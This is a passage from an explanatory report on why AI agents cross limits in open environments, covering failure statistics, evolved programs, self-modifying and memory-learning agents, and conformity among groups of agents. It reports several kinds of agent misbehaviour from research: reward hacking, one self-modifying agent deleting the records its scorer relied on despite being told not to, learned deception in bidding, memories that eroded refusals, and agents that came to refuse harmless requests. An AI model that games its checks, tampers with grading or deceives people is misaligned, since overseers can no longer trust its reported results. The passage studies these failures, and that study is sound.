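If an agent shows a behaviour about once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, but it will almost certainly occur within a million uses, even if the agent does not change. The developer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even an agent with a much higher failure rate, 3 in 1,000, has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

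The formula applies equally to a closed system with a million uses, but openness can raise both n and p. The developer of an open system does not decide how many people and agents will use it, or what they will ask of it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 language models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and found that the probability varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as with the model. Some users will also look for the prompts most likely to cause harm, in which case p is no longer an average over ordinary use.

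Developers can do better than wait for the first failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad response is

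1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few unusually dangerous queries, which a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous they will be in three steps:

1. They measure the elicitation probability of every test query, by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of one particular response.
2. They take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
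3. They plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

A straight line on this plot means that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful response, but would still have reason to worry.

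Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 queries was to produce a harmful response, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the probability about a third of the time, whereas a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful response.

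The method's main weakness in open environments is that it assumes later queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries adapt and that people find new uses for models. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, while public services handle billions of queries. They suggest applying the method to live traffic as well, which would make it less dependent on old data. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes borrowing techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry, where researchers have long had to estimate the probability of events they almost never see.

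### Many agents, and many copies of one agent

As agents join a system, the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs, while 1,000 agents, like the 1,000 telephone features, form 499,500. If each pair had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful interaction, the chance of at least one would be about 0.05% with 10 agents and 99% with 1,000.

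Most pairs of agents may never interact, and in a closed system the designer can decide which ones do, but an open environment has no such designer. Agents there can also affect each other without exchanging a message. For example, many may use the same public tool, so anyone who tampers with it affects all of them, or they may all react to a price that the others' purchases have moved. An organisation can test its agent in advance against imitations of the others, but Reid and colleagues point out that these imitations depend on the organisation's guesses about how the real agents work.

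The calculations so far treat each use, or each pair, as independent, but copies of one model have the same parameters and learned from the same data. An input that misleads one copy is therefore likely to mislead the others, usually in the same direction. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that the copies may then agree on a wrong answer, and that people may take the agreement as a sign of reliability.

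Shared weaknesses raise the risk that many agents fail at once, but not the risk that at least one fails. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a certain situation. If their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, but ten or more failures are extremely unlikely. If the agents are perfect copies that always fail together, there is only a 0.1% chance of any failure, but then all 1,000 fail. The average is one failure in either case. A bank or a hospital can usually cope with one failure at a time, but a thousand at once may overwhelm the safeguards meant to catch them.

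Copies of a model are also poor at checking each other's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found that when one copy handed work to another, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. With that degree of overlap, two copies that each fail on 1% of tasks would both fail on about 95 tasks in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. A company that multiplied the two failure rates would therefore underestimate how often both copies fail by a factor of about 95.

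### Rules for situations that nobody foresaw

An agent may cross a limit because nobody told it that the limit applied, rather than through the kind of random accident that p represents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, with a contract. A complete contract would specify the consequences of every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that such contracts are usually impossible to write. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 makes no provision for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for rotten peas.

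Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons for the gaps in contracts, and most of them apply to AI as well. People can't think of everything, and working out and writing down even what they could think of takes a lot of work. Some conditions are impossible to observe, or to describe without ambiguity. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later or would rather let a court settle the matter if it comes up. So a rule can be incomplete without anyone having been careless.

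In one of their examples, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward function counts only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person hired under a contract that mentions only boxes would walk around it. Human contracts have implied terms as well as written ones, and the worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

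The example is slightly dated, because a current language model has learned enough about human norms from text that it would probably steer around the vase. In 2018, systems trained only on a reward function had no such knowledge. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe harder versions. The boxes may contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely. An agent that knows many norms must still work out which one applies, and it will face this question more often if it meets strangers from many places than if it works in a single warehouse.

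The way developers reward an agent can also push it towards a limit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result in economics by Holmström and Milgrom about workers with several duties, only some of which are easy to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores have reason to neglect creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid for each completed repair have reason to recommend unnecessary ones. An agent trained to maximise sales has a similar reason to neglect honesty if its developers measure sales precisely and honesty hardly at all. In such cases it may be better to reward the measurable goal less strongly, even though the agent will then do worse on it.

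Many legal limits are also hard to write as complete rules. A program can check a speed limit, but a duty to take reasonable care requires someone to judge the circumstances. Other limits depend on conditions that an agent may fail to pass on. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which one company's agent sends customer data to another company's agent. The customer may have consented only to the first company's use of the data, and the second agent may receive it without that restriction. The first company cannot then undo the transfer or control what the other agent does with the data.

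### What no general method can check

All these problems would be easier if a program could examine any agent's code and report whether the agent would ever cross a given limit. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out such a program. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

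The proof works by contradiction, and *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal version. Suppose a verifier correctly labelled every program safe or unsafe. Someone could then write a program that ran a copy of the verifier on the program's own code and did the opposite of the result. If the label were "safe", the program would do something unsafe, and if it were "unsafe", the program would behave well. The verifier would be wrong either way, so no verifier can be right about every program. A similar proof shows that the halting problem is undecidable, which also limits what anyone can predict about the Game of Life.

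Rice's theorem rules out a single method for checking arbitrary programs, and Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary". A particular program may still be possible to check, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also points out. Engineers have proved important properties of ordinary software, to which the theorem applies just as much, by writing the software in a way that makes the proof manageable.

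Bounded systems are an exception. If a neural network always finishes its calculation and accepts only inputs of exactly L bits, a tester could in principle run it on all 2^L of them. The problem is therefore decidable, but testing every input is hopelessly slow. An input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output before release and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. They also suggest building systems from parts already proved safe, using only operations that preserve the proof.

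A filter of this kind guarantees only what its judge can recognise, so someone still has to write the judge's rules. A judge that examines one agent at a time will also miss joint harm, such as the two shops' high prices.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that a certificate for a finite system need not hold after the system modifies itself, and that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. That seems too strong as practical advice, because developers could allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a system is less general, but for many uses that loss would be acceptable.

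Undecidability is the weakest argument here against open environments, because Rice's theorem applies in closed ones too. The theorem rules out a universal checker, so people have to verify systems case by case. That work is harder in an open environment because nobody has a full list of the inputs and people can't inspect each other's agents.

### When the whole is more predictable than its parts

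More participants can also make a system easier to predict. An insurer cannot tell which customers will crash their cars this year, but it can estimate quite accurately how many will. If each of n agents makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, the share that err has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If agents err independently at a rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the share that err is 3 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.3 for 10,000. Someone planning for errors in the larger group could predict their number quite accurately.

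This reasoning depends on independence. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

√(p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n))

and no number of agents can bring it below √(p(1 − p)ρ). With a correlation of just 0.1, it is 9.9 percentage points for 100 agents and still 9.5 for 10,000. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, also predicts that correlated risk will persist as the population grows. Using models from different companies may not help much. In that study, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. Whether this holds outside financial markets is an open question.

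Estimates of correlation deserve some caution. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that measured similarity between models can almost disappear if the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence, or different models and questions. For instance, the baseline may or may not allow for some questions being hard for every model. That choice affects how much of the agreement counts as surprising, but not how many agents fail together on a given day.

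The researcher Daniel Trusilo makes a different version of the counter-argument about military swarms. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, he argues that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. Coordinated drones can achieve the swarm's objective in ways that nobody could foresee for any single drone, and their unpredictability makes the swarm harder to defend against. Trusilo infers that an ethical assessment has to state whether it applies to individual drones or to the whole swarm. The article includes no measurements, but it gives a plausible reason to doubt that emergence always means less control.

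Predictable totals help less with limits, because many limits apply to single acts. A drone swarm that destroys its target 99 times out of 100 is reliable, but the law still protects a civilian whom one drone attacks by mistake. A company may know that its agents will mishandle about 50 customers' records next year. The forecast lets it set aside money for compensation but doesn't prevent the mishandling. Predictable totals are most useful when the limit applies to a total, such as a bank's overall losses or a factory's annual emissions.

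### Diversity and institutions as correctives

Open environments also bring in people and programs with different knowledge, which may find errors that a single organisation would miss. How much this helps depends on how different they are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nancy Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. A more recent study by Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve language models tested on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were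 independent. Diversity helps, but calculations that assume independence overstate the benefit.

Institutions may be a more powerful corrective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can live with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and fear of a bad reputation fill the gaps. An open environment can have the same supports. Reid and colleagues describe agents whose owners voluntarily adopt common standards for identity and reputation, and some of the technology already exists. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets merchants and banks recognise when an AI agent, rather than the cardholder, is making a purchase.

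Many other ways of enforcing limits on agents are immature. A reputation system works badly if one agent can register under many names and recommend itself, and an agent with a short-lived identity has little reputation to lose. Dismissal and lawsuits do not deter a program, so they have to work through its owner, and someone must first be able to identify that owner. Sheth and colleagues argue that even if groups of agents develop cooperative habits without outside enforcement in controlled settings, that cooperation may not last in long-running or loosely constrained ones, where the same group dynamics can amplify failures.

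Owners can limit what an agent is able to do without waiting for these institutions. Reid and colleagues recommend a narrow set of tools and goals for agents that deal with strangers. A shop's assistant that can only look up products cannot spend money or delete a file, however many unforeseen requests it receives. It will also be less useful than an agent with wider powers.

How much these correctives help depends on whether the harm can be reversed, because courts, customer complaints and damaged reputations mostly take effect after a limit has been crossed. A shop can refund an overcharge weeks later, but it cannot make a medical record private again once another company's agent has passed it on.

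## Experiments with evolved, learning and self-modifying agents

The argument that AI systems will cross limits in open environments is mostly theoretical, but since at least 1990 researchers have seen programs do things nobody specified, often in research on something else. In most of these experiments, a search or learning process produces many variations of a program, scores them and builds on the best. The designers choose how programs are scored, and the behaviour results from the process.

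### Evolved programs

Digital evolution imitates breeding. A computer copies a population of programs with small random changes and usually scores each copy with a fitness function, a formula meant to capture what the experimenter wants. Programs with higher scores leave more copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them.

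In one experiment, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. The fitness function measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the measure to how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but the creatures still weren't jumping. They were long poles with a heavy top that kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

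In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The simulator could not store very large forces, so their values rolled over to zero. Software that braked with enormous force could therefore score as if it had put no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

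In Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990, small programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. The system had no fitness function. Ray expected to adjust it for perhaps years before anything interesting happened, but parasites evolved the first time it ran without crashing. A parasite lacked the code for copying itself and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. This made it shorter, so copying it took less processor time. Other programs then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways round it.

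Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 that researchers sent in. The collection is good evidence that such surprises recur across many laboratories and kinds of software, but it can't show what share of experiments produce one. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out.

### Hide-and-seek

Competition between learning agents can produce a series of surprises from a very simple score. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while seekers received the opposite. Any agent that strayed too far from the arena lost 10 points. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them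 in place, but they earned nothing for doing so. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

Training made actions that led to higher scores more likely, and six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. About 75 million games later, seekers used the ramps to jump into the shelters.
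4. Another 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed on top of the box and "surfed" it to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked every box before they built the shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the series of strategies to end with the fourth. In their standard set-up, reaching that strategy took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training on a large distributed system. They found that the sequence was fairly robust when the arena varied from game to game, but that fewer strategies appeared with less variation. They also thought that this arena probably allowed no more than six strategies, so the system was open-ended only for a time.

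Agents could surf on boxes because the program let them move themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it took the box with it. Baker and colleagues list this among the "small inaccuracies" in the environment that their agents were very skilled at exploiting. Some hiders also left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes as they went.

### Bugs in the environment and behaviour of the agent

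The same agents, with the same score and training, produced both the shelters and the surfing. The designers meant boxes to block the view, but the arena also let agents drive a box across the floor by standing on it and pulling, which nobody can do with a real box. Since the arena was supposed to behave roughly like a physical place, this was a bug in the environment, not in the agents. The agents had no way to learn from their training which features of the arena were intentional.

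The table applies the four questions from earlier, counting the simulator or arena as one of the parts.

| Case | A part departed from its specification? | Appears when parts run alone? | Effect of repairing the defect | Specification possible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toppling "jumpers" | No | Yes | No defect to repair | Yes, though Krcah's second attempt failed too |
| Aircraft brakes | Yes, the simulator | The wrong calculation does | Removes this exploit | Yes, correct physics |
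| Parasites in Tierra | No | No | No defect to repair | Yes, a ban on running a neighbour's code |
| Shelters and ramps | No | No | No defect to repair | Yes, a ban on moving objects |
| Box surfing | Yes, the arena | The faulty movement rule does | Removes surfing, but not other exploits | Yes, correct physics |

The last column looks easier in hindsight than it was, and the bans would have defeated the purpose of the experiments. None of these cases crossed an ethical or legal limit. They matter here because the process that produced them favours high scores whether they come from a clever use of the rules, a gap in the measure or a fault in the simulator. Repairing one fault does not change that process, which may well find another.

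Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to achieve, still occurs in much more capable systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and revise programs, and keeps versions that do well on an automatic evaluation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of its use on mathematical problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited weaknesses in the set-up of a problem instead of solving it.

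*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that reward hacking is frequent and very hard to foresee. AlphaEvolve's developers had given a list of common patterns to a second AI system, which reviewed each experiment before it began. The reviewer caught many problems in advance, but reward hacks still commonly appeared during the runs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program whose score is inflated by a reward hack may become the parent of much of the next generation. It proposes that a separate agent inspect each candidate and bar suspected cheats from having descendants.

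### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never feasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

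The experiment started with one agent, made from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools, and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the software picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new version then took a programming test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout.

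On SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The improvement also held with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. They kept all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour.

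In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues set the system to stop the language model from writing text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used, which it sometimes did. One version partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the records that the scoring program relied on, despite an instruction not to change them.

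By the four questions, this is closer to a bug than anything in hide-and-seek, because the agent departed from an instruction written in advance. But the behaviour depended on the whole setup, since an agent without access to its own code could not have done it. Fixing that version would not have removed the tendency either. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents cheated in this way more often when they could see the scoring program, so the team had already hidden it, but this did not prevent the cheating. The rate cannot be estimated from one reported case and only three test tasks per agent.

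*Hyperagents* (2026) extends this design by making the procedure that generates improvements modifiable too, so there are fewer parts that people can count on to stay the same.

But self-modification doesn't always make cheating more common. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop for eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. They then tested the agents on speeding up small pieces of code, a kind of task not used in the selection, and checked whether the gains survived inside a full program. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the last one. It was 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. There were only 38 test cases, so the fall amounts to about nine cases, and the result comes from a single line of descent.

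A likely reason is that the agents worked towards one score while a different, hidden score decided which versions survived, so a trick that raised only the visible score did not help a version survive. One of the changes also reminded the model that hidden data would decide its result. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which change was responsible, and they did not run the loop without the hidden score.

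The last agent also found a scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one of them failed, and repaired it without being asked. Both this agent and the one with the perfect score altered the system that was grading them, and someone had to read the code to distinguish this agent's repair from the other's cheating.

### Agents that learn from experience

An agent can also change without altering its own program, for instance by saving notes about past tasks and consulting them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended harm. They tested four ways this could happen: training a model on material it had generated, accumulating memories, making or downloading tools, and revising the order and arrangement of steps in the agent's workflow.

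The largest change came from memory. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba, spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved general lessons from them. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the lessons in its memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, but refusals rose only to 66.9%.

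Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have approved it, although each check used only ten questions. Every part was working, since the memory stored what had happened and the model repeated what had succeeded. Deleting that memory would remove this instance, but the agent would still tend to learn from ratings in this way. The firm could have prevented the harm with a written refund policy, so this is an ordinary case of missing specification.

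Shao and colleagues tested the same idea with 40 sets of past experiences and seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, several of the models chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the customer or the firm. Those models never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the experiences by hand, so the results show how strongly a misleading memory can affect an agent, but not how often agents acquire one.

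The workflow experiment amplified an existing fault, so it is not a clear case of emergence. An automatic search spent 20 rounds improving how a system based on another Qwen model solved harmless programming problems. The best arrangement wrote three answers independently and then combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step preferred detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a harmful request tends to do more harm. Neither drafting three answers nor preferring detail is a defect, but the model by itself had already complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Adding a safety instruction to the combining step lowered successful attacks only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

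Some of the other results are ordinary bugs. When agents made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, 65.5% of the trials ended unsafely. In just over half of those, the tool had a security flaw that a reviewer could have found by examining the tool alone.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause of the memory effect. They let agents based on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, and then gave them harmful ones. Every model became less safe on all three sets of tests. With memories, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful browsing tasks, up from 37%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the longer prompts did not cause the increase. They think it happened because the memories record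 how to get tasks done and contain almost nothing about when to refuse.

This is the hardest of the memory cases to describe as a bug. Each memory is harmless, so a rule allowing agents to save only harmless memories would have allowed all of them. There is also no faulty memory to delete, because the harm grew with the number of memories the agent consulted. A new safety test after every batch of learning would detect the problem but would not identify a fix. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

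Competition can lead agents to learn harmful behaviour even when no one asks for anything harmful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for bids and revised their strategies over time. Deception emerged as a stable strategy, and agents won bids with it although their abilities had not changed. Pricing programs that learn from each other's moves pose a related problem.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that have carried out harmful requests can do harm again when given harmless ones. Their agents saved successful procedures as reusable "skills". In each of 25 sequences, an agent alternated between harmful tasks and related harmless ones. The researchers then erased everything except the skills and set three more harmless tasks. For example, an agent that had once obeyed a request to send private configuration files to an outside server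 might do so again when a later user asked only for the standard set-up. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 did harm in the final tasks.

Here a reviewer can find the fault by reading the saved skill, and deleting the skill stops that particular harm. For one agent, automatic checks when it saved and retrieved skills cut the rate of harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4%. However, the experimenters planted the harmful tasks and built them around patterns they already knew could carry over. All the agents also used the same language model. To estimate a rate for ordinary use from these results, one would need to know how often real users ask for something harmful, how often the agent complies and saves the method, and how often it retrieves that method for a later task.

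## Experiments on conformity and the spread of cheating

An agent that learns from experience can pick up harmful habits from its own past. In a group, it can also pick them up from other agents by reading what they write, even if no agent's program changes. Researchers have studied how shared behaviour starts and spreads in groups of language-model agents, beginning with choices that don't matter, which make the effect of the interaction itself easier to see.

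### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play the naming game, a standard way to study how a group settles on a shared word. The journal *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. A typical group had 24 agents, all copies of one model, and ten letters to choose from. A single interaction goes like this:

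1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. It shows each agent the ten letters in random order, along with a record of that agent's last five interactions: the letters that it and its partners chose, and the points it won or lost.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The software adds the result to both agents' memories and picks another pair.

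The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points. They don't mention a group, and no agent is rewarded for making the whole group agree. Yet groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. An agent usually repeats a letter that has just matched and drops one that hasn't, so a letter's small lead tends to grow.

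The groups did not choose all letters equally often. When the whole alphabet was available, they always settled on A, but individual agents already preferred A, so this was a trait of the model. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no memory showed no significant preference for either letter, yet groups favoured one of them. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

They traced the bias to how agents respond to a mixed history. A Llama 3.1 agent that has played M against Q and then Q against M, losing both times, picks M next in 85% of cases. When the letters are swapped throughout that history, it picks Q in only 45% of cases, whereas an agent with no preference between the letters would pick Q in 85%. On average, agents chose M with a probability of 51% in their first interaction, 49% in their second and 56% in their third. After that, they met M more often in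 successful interactions, which reinforced the choice of M. Testing a single agent 10,000 times with a blank memory would not have revealed the bias.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how a single agent responds to every possible memory and used the results to simulate groups of many sizes, with eleven pairs of words and four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference that individual agents had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. With "her" and "his", individual agents of all four models had nearly the same leanings, but groups of agents running on two of the models settled on "her" and groups running on the other two settled on "his". Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every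 group that reached agreement chose the same word.

Groups can also abandon a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the group's starting letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure.

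### Could the models just be recalling a familiar game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that any of this is spontaneous. The models' training data probably includes the large scientific literature on the naming game. When Barrie and Törnberg gave the instructions to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation had a built-in rule favouring words that had already matched.

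Flint Ashery and colleagues say in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that such rules are a normal part of the naming game. They also found that models shown the instructions interpreted them as describing a game against one partner. If every agent had kept the first letter that worked with its first partner, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed.

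The objection makes the shared conventions less surprising. It does much less to explain the collective bias, since knowing how coordination games work gives no reason to prefer M to Q. Whether a model learned a habit from scientific papers or worked it out during the game may not matter much for safety, because either way the group ends up with a preference that testing its members with blank memories would not reveal.

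### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment without the points and the memories. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. The software then picks one agent at a time, shows it which option each of the others currently supports, and prompts it to choose one. The instructions don't tell the agent to follow the majority.

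One formula described nine of the ten models well. Let m be the share of the group that supports the first option minus the share that supports the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Suppose 75 of 100 agents support the first option, so that m is 0.5. An agent with β = 0 ignores them and picks the first option half the time. With β = 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with β = 3, 95%.

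Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which many atoms line up with one another. It implies that a group of N agents will reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so there was a limit to how large a group could be and still agree in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

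The evidence for the largest groups is thin because there was only one full run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier. After the study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026, De Marzo told the journalist Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that it shows a "basic ingredient" of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

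Agents sometimes follow a majority against their own leanings. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the exercise with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social. They added a number h to the formula for the model's own leaning:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 supports its preferred opinion 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the group opposes that opinion. A group of such agents that starts evenly divided will drift towards the opinion they all prefer. If the same group starts with 90% on the other side, it will stay there, with about 94% of its members opposing the opinion each would tend to choose in a divided group.

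For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck in this way, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. For some pairs, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to switch the group's opinion, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. Other opinions were much more robust. Gemma groups returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels even after 225 stubborn agents had joined a group of 50 and left.

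"Collective misalignment" is a strong name for a group settling on the opposite of what it would normally choose, especially since a few of the 100 pairs were about matters like tea and coffee. The result would be more worrying if groups reversed something developers had deliberately trained into a model, such as a refusal to help with fraud, but these experiments did not test that.

### Identical choices and poor group judgement

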